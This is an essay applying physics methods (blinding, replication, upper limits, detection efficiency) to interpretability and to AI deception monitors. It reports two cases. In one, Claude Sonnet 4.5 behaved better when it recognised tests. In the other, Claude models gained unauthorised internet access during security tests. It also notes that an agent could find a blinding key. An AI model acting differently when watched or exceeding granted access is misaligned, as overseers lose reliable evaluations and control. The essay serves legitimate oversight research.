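A faithfulness score can have a secret offset too. In the worked error budget, a circuit scored 0.82, or 0.75 with a different ablation. If the software adds 0.31 to every score, the researcher sees 1.13 and 1.06. The shift is still 0.07, so she can complete the whole table of systematic uncertainties without knowing the true score. This removes the temptation to stop looking for problems once the circuit looks faithful. However, she could work out the offset by scoring the full network, whose true score is exactly 1. Bernauer and colleagues describe the same problem in physics,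 where a known value in one part of the data can reveal a hidden scale factor. The software should therefore not score the full network or any other case with a known answer.

A program can replace the name of each attention head with a random code before the researcher sees its patching score. She then chooses the metric, the threshold and the treatment of outliers without knowing which heads they favour. This keeps her from choosing an analysis because it picks out the heads that earlier papers made famous. A score may still reveal a head's name if the head is known for an unusually large effect. Diagrams of connections also reveal information about a head's layer, because connections run from earlier layers to later ones. Shuffling names only within each layer avoids that problem and still leaves 12 candidates for each code in GPT-2 small.

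Blind grading can test whether the written labels for a sparse autoencoder's features are accurate. Suppose a researcher's colleague mixes 100 of the labelled features with 100 from an autoencoder trained on a randomised network. Graders score all 200 labels without knowing which are which, so they can't favour features they hope are meaningful. If they accept 78% of the real labels and 70% of the controls, the difference is 8 ± 6 percentage points, which is too uncertain to show that the real labels are better.

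Graders may still recognise the controls, since features from randomised networks often respond to a single word. The colleague can make this harder by choosing real and control features that respond to a similar range of words. The person who hands out the labels should not know the key either, because they could reveal it without meaning to. Klein and Roodman give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people who knew the answer.

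In a sealed-prompt test, another person sets aside some prompts, preferably whole templates, while the researcher develops a circuit on the rest. She fixes the circuit and the scoring method, writes down what she expects, and then runs the sealed prompts once. This prevents her from tuning the circuit to the prompts used to test it. The protection weakens if the sealed prompts closely resemble the visible ones, or if she uses them repeatedly. For example, if she tries 20 equally good circuits on them, each with an independent statistical error of 0.02, and reports the best score, that score will be almost 0.04 too high on average. Interpretability has the advantage that someone can write new prompts after the analysis is fixed, so the researcher can't have seen them beforehand.

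A colleague gives the researcher activations from a trained network and a randomised one, labelled only A and B. Because she isn't told which is which, she has to put the same effort into both. A researcher who knew might keep adjusting the method until the trained network gave a result, then run the null test only once. After fixing the analysis, she says which network she thinks is trained. If she were guessing, she would be right half the time for one pair, but would get five pairs in a row right only once in 32 attempts. However, the two kinds of network are easy to tell apart without the analysis, for example by the sizes of their activations or the text they produce. Replacing the randomised network with an early training checkpoint makes this harder.

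**Planted behaviours** are the closest equivalent of LIGO's fake signal. One team trains hidden behaviours into some of a set of models, or none, and gives the whole set to a second team to investigate. The second team therefore can't assume that there is something to find, or dismiss a strange result too quickly. The unaltered models also show how often the investigators raise false alarms. Traces left by the training may give the answer away, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn, and so may file dates or a comparison with the published weights. LIGO's bugs are also a reason to check the planted behaviour, which may differ from the one the first team intended.

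### Actual uses are rare

Of these designs, only planted behaviours have a clear record of use. The four teams that searched for a hidden objective in 2025 worked blind, as did the AI agent in AuditBench. Some automated scoring is also effectively blind, because a language model can check feature descriptions against texts without being told which network the features came from.

*Preregistration* means publishing a plan for the analysis before seeing the data. Medical journals require it for clinical trials, partly to stop researchers from repeating a trial until it gives the desired result. Preregistered interpretability studies seem to be very rare, if there are any. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) makes the related recommendation that researchers derive falsifiable predictions about every component of a proposed mechanism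 and use tests that would probably refute the proposal if it were wrong. A preregistration could record those predictions with a date.

*Flexible Yet Fair*, written for psychologists, recommends blinding alongside preregistration. A preregistered plan can fail when the data contain something nobody anticipated, such as a group of prompts that the network answers at random. A blinded analyst can still adapt to such surprises, because the result stays hidden. However, blinding needs at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to analyse them.

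Researchers outside interpretability also neglect these practices. Nautilus' *The Best Way to Reduce Research Bias Is Hiding in Plain View* reports on a survey of 492 studies in ecology, evolution and animal behaviour. Only about 13% of the experiments open to this bias reported any blinding.

### Where blinding fits badly

Much interpretability research is exploratory. A researcher may look through features or attention patterns until something suggests a hypothesis, and until then there is no defined result to hide. In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman describes the same difficulty in searches for new particles of unknown mass, where there is no obvious place to put the box that hides the signal, and adds that these searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. A reasonable compromise is to explore openly, then test the hypothesis blind on new prompts or another network, and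 report the two stages separately.

Klein and Roodman say that none of their blinding techniques works when a person identifies signals by inspecting each event. Many interpretability claims depend on this kind of judgement, made by reading examples one at a time, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the field largely qualitative. A verbal explanation such as "this head copies names" has no number to which researchers could add a hidden offset. They can hide which head produced an example, or have other people judge the explanation, but they first have to turn the explanation into predictions that can be right or wrong.

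Peeking is also much easier in interpretability than in the muon experiment. The muon physicists could not retake their data with a clock whose true frequency they knew, whereas anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can rerun a patching experiment in minutes and see the real names of the heads. Chekanov warns that blinding is poorly suited to small teams with easy access to their data, and many interpretability teams fit that description.

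But perfect security may be unnecessary. LIGO relied on its scientists' honour. Bernauer and colleagues aim to prevent bias and accidental leaks, not to stop a determined cheat, so they encrypt part of the data and require two of three key holders to agree before anyone can unlock it. An interpretability team could copy this with little effort. Where even that is impractical, Chekanov suggests that physicists follow selection rules set by groups not involved in the search. Interpretability researchers could similarly adopt thresholds and replacement values that other people chose before the study began.

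### Automated researchers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers already automate parts of this work, including the search for circuits, the description of features and the first checks of a hypothesis. In some ways, an AI agent that does the analysis is easier to blind than a person. A supervisor can give the agent coded data, keep the key on another computer and record every command the agent runs. A person who sees the answer by accident can't forget it, but a supervisor can replace an agent that has seen it with a fresh copy.

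A supervisor could also use fresh copies of an agent to measure experimenter's bias. Suppose the supervisor gives 100 copies the same task, along with a published score to compare with. Half of them see results that are 0.10 too high, and half see results that are 0.10 too low. After the supervisor subtracts these offsets, the two groups should agree on average. If the group that saw high results averages 0.80 and the other averages 0.84, and individual results vary by 0.05, the difference is 0.04 ± 0.01. Either the copies that saw low scores pushed them up, or the copies that saw high scores pushed them down. This estimate of bias would apply to that agent and task, not to human researchers, but it could go into the error budget of a study that used the agent.

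Automating the analysis creates new ways for blinding to fail. A language model may have read about the Mary-and-John circuit during training and recognise the heads despite their codes. An agent that can search the computer it runs on may find the key to those codes. The supervisor can also run the agent ten times and publish the most attractive circuit, which brings back the bias that blinding was meant to remove. To prevent this, the supervisor has to fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

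## Having other people repeat the measurement

An error budget covers only the sources of error its makers thought of, and blinding does not catch honest mistakes. People with different habits and equipment may notice what the first team missed, though how much they can find depends on what they change about the measurement.

### Rerunning, repeating and changing the method

The easiest check is to run the original code on the original data, which *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* calls reproduction. It can fail simply because a file is missing or a setting wasn't recorded. Two processors may also round a number differently, and if that number is close to a threshold in the program, every later step can change. Circuit searches that remove one connection at a time are vulnerable to this, because each removal affects the next decision. Particle physicists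 guard against such failures by freezing the version of every program an analysis uses. A successful rerun confirms that the code produces the published figures, but it repeats any fault in the code, the data or the reasoning.

Replicating a measurement in particle physics often means running the same experiment for longer, which changes the statistical fluctuations but leaves the systematic errors as they were. Drawing new prompts from an old template has much the same effect on a patching score. To test for systematic errors, the second team has to change more of the method.

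| What the second team changes | What a disagreement can expose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Missing files, unrecorded settings, rounding |
| The code, written afresh for the same network and prompts | Bugs, and choices the paper did not mention |
| The prompts | A result that depended on the original sample |
| The method, such as exact patching instead of gradients | A false assumption behind one of the methods |
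| The network's random seed | A mechanism that depends on the starting weights |
| The model family or the training data | A mechanism peculiar to one kind of model |

Whether two results agree depends on their uncertainties. If one group reports 0.82 ± 0.03 and another reports 0.70 ± 0.04, the difference is 0.12 with an uncertainty of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, so the difference is 2.4 times its uncertainty. With ±0.10 on each, the same two scores would agree, but the replication would be a weak test. The 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit has no stated uncertainty, so nobody can say whether a second group's 80% would confirm or contradict it.

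### The gravitational constant

Newton's gravitational constant, *G*, sets the strength of the attraction between two masses. This force is tiny between objects small enough for a laboratory, and after more than 225 years of trying, physicists still know *G* much less precisely than other constants. Recent values differ by about one part in 10,000, which is more than their stated uncertainties can explain. To try to find out why, the American measurement laboratory NIST spent ten years repeating an experiment by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris. BIPM's two published values were the highest in the official record.

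NIST used BIPM's own apparatus, which moved to Maryland in 2016. Four metal cylinders stand on a turntable around four smaller ones, which sit on a disc that hangs from a thin metal ribbon. The outer cylinders attract the inner ones and twist the ribbon. The physicists can let the disc turn and measure the angle, or hold it still with a voltage and calculate the force from that voltage. NIST made both measurements with copper cylinders and then repeated them with sapphire.

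As NIST recounts, the physicist Stephan Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French value, so he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the cylinders. Schlamminger was ready to reveal the number in 2022, but at the last minute he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened the envelope on 11 July 2024, during a talk at a conference in Colorado. The number had to be fairly large and negative for his result to match the French one, but although it was negative, it was too large.

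After almost two more years of analysis, the team published a value of 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² in April 2026. NIST puts this 0.0235% below the French result. Against BIPM's corrected value of 6.67554, the gap is 0.025%, or about ten times BIPM's stated uncertainty.

*Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first replication of a high-precision measurement of *G*. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) does not count it as independent, because the two teams used the same balance. Agreement would have been less convincing for that reason, since both results could contain the same error. But the results disagreed, and sharing the balance helps narrow down why. A flaw in the basic design would probably have shifted both results alike, so the cause more likely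 lies in something that differed, such as NIST's modifications, the calibration or a mistake by one of the teams.

The replication also revealed a difference between methods that a single value of *G* would have hidden. NIST describes its copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but Kumar calculates that the four values (two materials, two methods) scatter 2.9 times more than their stated uncertainties allow. With both materials, letting the disc turn gave a higher *G* than holding it still. BIPM's results differ in the same direction, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. A constant stray torque of about two trillionths of a newton metre would fit NIST's data, and much better than an error proportional to the force would. Such a torque would shift the copper results by about 0.006%, so it cannot explain the whole gap between the laboratories. Physicists could test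 the idea by changing the distance between the cylinders, because a constant torque causes a larger relative error when the attraction is weaker.

### Dark uncertainty

Before the NIST result, the official record contained 16 values of *G*. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) compares the spread of those values with the uncertainties the experimenters had stated. In units of 10⁻¹¹, the standard deviation of the values is 0.00109, while the median stated uncertainty is 0.00026.

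A fairer comparison gives the more precise values more weight. We can divide each value's distance from the weighted mean by its stated uncertainty, square the results and add them up. For 16 values with correct uncertainties, the total should be about 15. Kumar, who also allows for correlations between experiments, gets 196. Dividing by 16 and taking the square root gives 3.5, so the values scatter about three and a half times as much as they should. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the physical constants, multiplies all the uncertainties on *G* by 3.9 so that every value lies within two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended one.

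The excess is called *dark uncertainty* because it appears in nobody's error budget and shows up only when people compare results. Some of it comes from ordinary mistakes. Seven of the 16 values differ from those first published, in most cases because someone later found an omission or an error. One Chinese result rose by about 0.035% after corrections for the air that the heavy masses displaced and for their uneven density. BIPM had accidentally applied a density correction twice.

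Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor penalises good experiments along with bad ones. Merkatas and colleagues instead let the amount of dark uncertainty vary from one result to another, with more for values far from the consensus. Neither approach identifies why the results disagree. Kumar finds that NIST's value is unsurprising if its uncertainties are too small by the same factor as the older ones, but remains a clear outlier if NIST's uncertainties are correct.

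Interpretability researchers could do this arithmetic with very few results. Say four groups measure the faithfulness of one circuit, using the same definition, and report 0.82, 0.74, 0.90 and 0.70, each ± 0.03. The standard deviation of the four is 0.089. The dark uncertainty is what has to be added in quadrature to 0.03 to reach that figure:

√(0.089² − 0.03²) ≈ 0.08

Each group's error budget therefore omits error almost three times as large as the total it lists. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four groups, but a single group could not have made it.

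### How often measurements disagree

*G* is an extreme case of a common problem. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2018) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. The table gives the share of pairs that differ by more than a given number of combined uncertainties.

| Field | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
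| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

The last row, which has the most disagreement, comes from exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as pieces of one archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. One possible reason for the greater disagreement is that expectations make published results in the other fields agree too well. Another is that the exercises include some difficult measurements, such as genetic contamination of food. But Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published years apart, which suggests shared methods or shared expectations.

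Physicists have published uncertainties for generations, yet about one in 40 pairs of measurements of the same quantity still differs by more than five times the uncertainty. Interpretability researchers have only begun publishing uncertainties, so their first error budgets will probably be too small as well.

### A dispute over networks that combine permutations

The best-documented replication in interpretability concerns a task with a complete mathematical description. A small network with one hidden layer receives two permutations, or reorderings, of five items and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible input pairs, and researchers can test them all.

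Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) claimed that the networks look up the matrices for their two inputs, multiply them and check the product against the matrix for each possible answer. The paper gave four kinds of evidence. The predicted pattern accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. The first and last layers stored the matrices, and the hidden layer contained the product. Deleting the parts that this method would need ruined the network's performance, while deleting the rest did no harm.

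In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found neither the stored matrices nor the multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They found instead that neurons sort permutations into sets called *cosets*, such as the 24 permutations that move item 1 to position 5. If the combined permutation belongs to a neuron's set, the contributions from the two inputs cancel and the neuron does not activate. With five items and five positions there are 25 such sets, and knowing which of them contain the combined permutation is enough to identify it. Over 99% of the neurons in 228 networks favoured cosets to some degree, usually very strongly. Stander and colleagues also proved that a network using cosets would produce much the same pattern of outputs that Chughtai and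 colleagues had taken as evidence of matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described single neurons correctly without explaining how the neurons work together. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each neuron handles one pair of these vectors. Chughtai and colleagues had seen that a neuron's weights are built from matrix entries, and Stander and colleagues had seen that they are constant on cosets. The weights are constant on cosets because the permutations that carry a given vector to the same place form a coset.

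Wu and colleagues checked their explanation by converting it into a proof about each network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated the margin between its output for the right answer and its next-highest output. They also calculated the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make it possible to prove high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input.

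Wu and colleagues did this for 100 networks. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for all of them, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of those depart from the account. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the conversion into a proof may have been too cautious.

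The third study also showed that some evidence in the second was weaker than it had seemed. Stander and colleagues had tested their account with interventions, such as reversing the sign of one input's contribution, and the networks had responded as predicted. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit, and the results went in the same direction.

Unlike the laboratories measuring *G*, which disagree only about its value, the groups here disagreed about what their data meant, even though they agreed on much of it, including the concentration of the weights on certain matrices. Dark uncertainty cannot express such a disagreement, because two algorithms cannot be averaged. The dispute was settled by an account that explained both sets of observations, together with a test strict enough that a wrong account could fail it. *Sequential Group Composition*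 (2026) now treats the two earlier accounts as unified.

### Circuits and autoencoders in language models

Shi et al. and Miller et al. both retested the published Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit still beat random ones, but it contained unnecessary connections, and the original score of 87% depended on the scoring method. Both groups tested the claim about GPT-2 small more severely than a rerun would have, but they could not show whether another network solves the task in the same way.

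Two criticisms of sparse autoencoders have replicated well. Heap and colleagues found high description scores for randomised Pythia networks, and Gerasimov and colleagues found them again for a randomised GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose found that a new training seed changes many of the features, and so did Gerasimov's group. So if a second group gets the same high description score for a trained network, it has confirmed the score, but not that the features are concepts the network learned.

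### A place to publish checks

Checking someone else's result rarely leads to a paper, so few people do it. The initiative Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) mentions it in a proposal for continuous public review to supplement pre-publication review.

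A proposed website would let researchers post failed replications, partial results and small corrections at any time. Much of this material now sits in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find it and it may vanish. Reviewers would build up a public record of their work, as programmers do with code. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines it could keep revising. The site would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and warn everyone following the claim if one of them turned out to be false. AI agents would trace these dependencies and could rerun the code.

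Lan and colleagues concede that the platform needs active users and does not have them yet. Their main example is the dispute over permutations. A platform would have helped with part of it, by giving Stander and colleagues a place to post their list of the evidence they could not replicate. But resolving the dispute took new mathematics and 100 newly trained networks, and the resolution came 20 months after the first paper. Better-organised comments might have drawn attention to the conflict sooner, but someone would still have had to do that work.

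### When replications are not independent

Five teams that use the same software library may all inherit its defaults. Say each team's score has an independent uncertainty of 0.03 and a shared one of 0.06, which comes from the library's way of choosing replacement values. If the teams treat their results as independent, they will give the average an uncertainty of

√((0.03² + 0.06²)/5) = 0.03

but averaging doesn't reduce the shared part, so the correct figure is

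√(0.03²/5 + 0.06²) ≈ 0.06

Comparing the results will not reveal the problem either, because the five scores will scatter by only about 0.03, which looks like excellent agreement. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* warns about shared errors of this kind and includes a false result whose replications were "alarmingly successful". Shared ideas have the same effect as shared code. If every team assumes that concepts are directions in activation space, none of them will find a concept stored in another form. Replications by ten copies of one AI agent are also closer to one independent replication than to ten.

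Only the developer can repeat a measurement of the inside of a **closed model**, because outsiders can send it prompts but cannot read or change its activations. Outsiders can test the method on an open model, but this does not check the claim about the closed one. Physicists face a similar problem when only one machine can make a measurement. The muon collaboration had five teams analyse the same data with separate hidden offsets. A developer could do the same, or give an outside team access to the weights. Either step would catch errors in the analysis, but not a fault in tools or data that all the teams share.

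Time is also short. NIST could spend ten years on *G* because the constant will not change, but developers replace their leading models within months, so a careful replication may appear when few people still use the model. Researchers can still check the claim if the model's weights are open, but whether the result matters depends on how much the old model has in common with the new one.

### Should a mechanism recur in another model?

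The gravitational constant *G* has the same value in Paris and Maryland, so when two laboratories disagree about it, at least one has made an error. But two networks can perform the same task in different ways, so a failed replication on a new model could mean either that one of the teams made an error or that the claim is true of one network and not the other. To find out which, the second team should first repeat the measurement on the original weights, where the answer ought to be the same, and only then move to another network.

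Chughtai and colleagues distinguish *strong universality*, where networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from *weak universality*, where they share underlying principles but each network applies them in its own somewhat arbitrary way. Their results on permutation networks supported only the weak kind, since different seeds led to different choices and numbers of matrix representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves something similar for an idealised model of training. In that model, a neuron's random starting weights determine which representation it learns, and all the non-trivial ones are equally likely. Even the more general account by Wu and colleagues fitted only about half of the networks, although only their seeds differed.

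A broad description may hold for other networks even when a detailed one does not. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on clock-like arithmetic use approximate cosets, which would connect them to the permutation networks. It proposes testing the idea on other tasks in the same family.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott asks what it would mean for two language models to have the same circuit. Their components might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way or occupy similar regions of weight space. A claim about one model may hold for another in one of these senses but not in others. A claim like "Head 4 in layer 3 does this" is unlikely to hold for another model at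 all, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

Trott tested two of these senses on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. The timing was very consistent. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes. This is a favourable case, since looking one token back is simple and useful to any language model. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they do for the model.

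Researchers can report recurrence as the share of networks in a stated population that have the mechanism. If all nine seeds of one model have it, the true share among such seeds is at least 66%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to networks with the same architecture and training data. More seeds would make it more precise but would provide no evidence about other model families.

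## Using an interpretability result in a safety decision

A careful replication can take years, and a developer usually has to decide whether to release a model long before then. The evidence may be no more than a statement such as "we searched the model's activations and found no sign of deception". How reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to find any deception that was there.

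### Turning "nothing found" into an upper limit

When the Brookhaven physicists opened their box and found none of the kaon decays they were looking for, they could put an upper limit on how often the decay happens, but they could not conclude that it never does.

The same calculation works for a probe. Suppose a developer runs a deception probe on *N* independent conversations and it never fires. Let *r* be the share of conversations in which the model deceives, and ε the probe's *detection efficiency*, the share of deceptive conversations it catches. If the probe gives no false alarms, each conversation triggers it with probability ε*r*, so

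P(no detections) = (1 − ε*r*)ᴺ ≈ exp(−*N*ε*r*)

This probability is 5% when *N*ε*r* = ln 20 ≈ 3. A higher rate of deception would make a silent probe even less likely, so the 95% upper limit is

*r* < 3 / (*N*ε)

When 10,000 conversations produce no detection, the limit depends only on the efficiency. The last column assumes that the model will hold a million conversations a day.

| Detection efficiency | 95% upper limit on the rate | Deceptive conversations a day at that limit |
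|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 in 8,000 | 375 |
| 20% | 3 in 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Unknown | None | Anything up to a million |

Suppose the developer will release the model only if the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same absence of detections supports release if the probe's efficiency is 80%, but not if it is 20%. At 20%, the developer would need 15,000 conversations without a detection to reach the threshold. If the efficiency is unknown, it could be zero, so no number of conversations would be enough.

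Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), "but failure to do so tells us little". But under the formula, such a failure is informative if someone has measured the efficiency, for example on models with planted behaviours, and the measurement applies to the model in question.

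The conversations also have to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 conversations come from only ten templates, and whether the model deceives depends on the template alone. The developer then has ten cases instead of 10,000, and the limit at 80% efficiency rises to about 32%. Even with independent conversations, the developer would need 3.75 million without a detection to show that a model deceives less than once in a million conversations.

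### Cases that never reach the detector

Physicists often split detection efficiency into *acceptance*, which is the share of events that reach the detector, and the share of those events that the detector registers. Overall efficiency therefore can't exceed acceptance, even if the detector registers every event that reaches it.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 show how acceptance can fail for a language model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers computed a *steering vector*, the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. When they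 subtracted this vector from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

If the original tests had consisted of 1,000 independent conversations, the formula would have given an upper limit of 0.3% at 100% efficiency, far below the 8% that appeared after steering. More conversations would have lowered the limit and made it more misleading. The 8% is also uncertain, as Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to verify whether a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test or from a side effect of the intervention. One null test would be to subtract random vectors of the same length. If they also raised the rate to 8%, the steering result would provide little evidence about the effect of test awareness.

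Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an acceptance problem in a search of transcripts. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests because a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought this could have happened and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that it had overlooked.

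Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Four incidents are a small calibration sample. A search with an efficiency of 47% would find all four only 5% of the time, so the efficiency is probably higher. But at 47%, finding no new incidents would still be compatible with about six undiscovered ones. All four known incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so even this estimate is optimistic if undiscovered incidents look different.

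### A probe that watches a million conversations

A monitor runs continuously and alerts someone when it fires, so false alarms matter as much as misses. In this invented example, a model holds a million conversations a day and deceives the user in ten of them. The monitor is a probe that, on test data, catches 80% of deceptive conversations and fires on 0.1% of harmless ones. The developer's reviewers can read 1,200 alerts a day. In deployment, the probe still catches 80% of deceptive conversations, but its false-alarm rate rises to 0.5%, perhaps because real users write fiction and the test conversations contained none.

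| | False-alarm rate of 0.1% | False-alarm rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alerts a day | 8 | 8 |
| False alerts a day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| Share of alerts that reviewers can read | 100% | 24% |
| Deceptive conversations that reviewers see | 8 | about 2 |

The probe still detects eight of the ten deceptive conversations, but the reviewers now see only about two, so the whole system's efficiency has fallen from 80% to 19%. The developer could raise the alert threshold until false alarms return to 1,000 a day. If that lowers the probe's efficiency to 50%, reviewers will see five deceptive conversations, which is more than two but fewer than the eight expected from the test data.

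An accuracy figure would hide all this. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly, but a monitor that never fires classifies 99.999% correctly, because only ten in a million conversations are deceptive.

A statistical error bar would not help much either. If the probe fired on 10 of 10,000 harmless test conversations, its false-alarm rate was 0.10 ± 0.03%, and the developer would expect 1,000 ± 300 false alerts a day. The 5,000 that arrive are far outside this range because the error bar covers only sampling error, not the change in the kind of conversation between testing and deployment.

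The developer can measure the new false-alarm rate quickly. Almost every conversation is harmless, so almost every alert is false, and one day's count gives the rate to within about 1.4%. Misses are much harder to count. The probe overlooks two deceptive conversations a day, and reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations would have only a 2% chance of finding one of them.

The developer can measure the probe's efficiency by mixing staged deceptive conversations into the live stream, as LIGO did with fake signals. If the probe catches 80 out of 100, its efficiency for conversations of that kind is 80 ± 4%. Real deception may look different, so the error budget should include a separate uncertainty for that difference.

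Adding a quick first stage, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts, reduces the number of cases that need a careful reading, but each stage can miss some deceptive conversations. If each of two stages catches 90% of the deceptive conversations that reach it, together they catch 81%.

### Why test accuracy may not carry over

This kind of shift occurs when probes trained on short, clearly labelled sentences are put to real use. Nanda and colleagues report that most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models, complicated environments, agents and long chains of reasoning.

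The Google DeepMind team found that probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features mostly did not generalise better than ordinary probes to unfamiliar data. They had expected an improvement because they thought a classifier people can understand should be more robust. A probe therefore still needs to be tested on new kinds of data, even when people can understand its features.

A probe can also learn a narrower concept than its name suggests. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". If every lie in the benchmark contains such an admission, the detector gets an excellent score but fails on a model that plans a deception without stating it.

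Lan and colleagues warn of a related fault in single features of a sparse autoencoder. In *absorption*, a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to fire on some examples of it. For instance, a general feature for dishonesty might not fire when a more specific feature for financial fraud does. They recommend checking recall, because the examples on which a feature fires can't reveal the ones it misses.

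A developer can estimate the effect of such shifts before release by testing the probe on several kinds of data it was not trained on. Suppose the probe's efficiency is 95% on new conversations like those in its training data, 80% on much longer ones and 60% on ones with tool use. If the model will mostly work as an agent, the developer should use 60% to calculate the upper limit. The spread in efficiency also suggests how wrong the estimate could be for an untested kind of conversation.

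The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood". It adds that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops. An efficiency measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's.

### How developers and evaluators describe reliability

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026). *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, describes the team's move away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. One reason for the move is that models increasingly solve problems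 without writing down their reasoning, which makes it less useful to read what they write.

A monitor can still be valuable as a secondary defence if it catches what other monitors miss. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's written output misses 20% of deceptive conversations and one that reads its activations misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both fail in only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of cases. If the activation monitor misses everything the text monitor misses, the figure stays at 20%. This overlap matters more to the decision than the activation monitor's score alone, and the developer can measure it by running both monitors on the same staged conversations and counting how many escape both.

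The same issue arises when a developer combines several arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in a model's behaviour, and supports this with four narrower claims. Two draw on experience with earlier models and with deliberately harmful training, one concerns how the company trained the current models, and one relies on its assessment of their behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could weaken more than one of the claims at once, just as an error in the cylinder's radius affected both its volume and its area.

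METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk, which in the language of upper limits is a doubt about detection efficiency. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

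### The pragmatic case against a full budget

Many interpretability researchers would rather spend their time testing whether a tool works. Nanda and colleagues set out this *pragmatic* position for Google DeepMind in December 2025. They want researchers to choose a *proxy task*, which is a task on today's models that has a checkable outcome and tracks progress towards a larger goal. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

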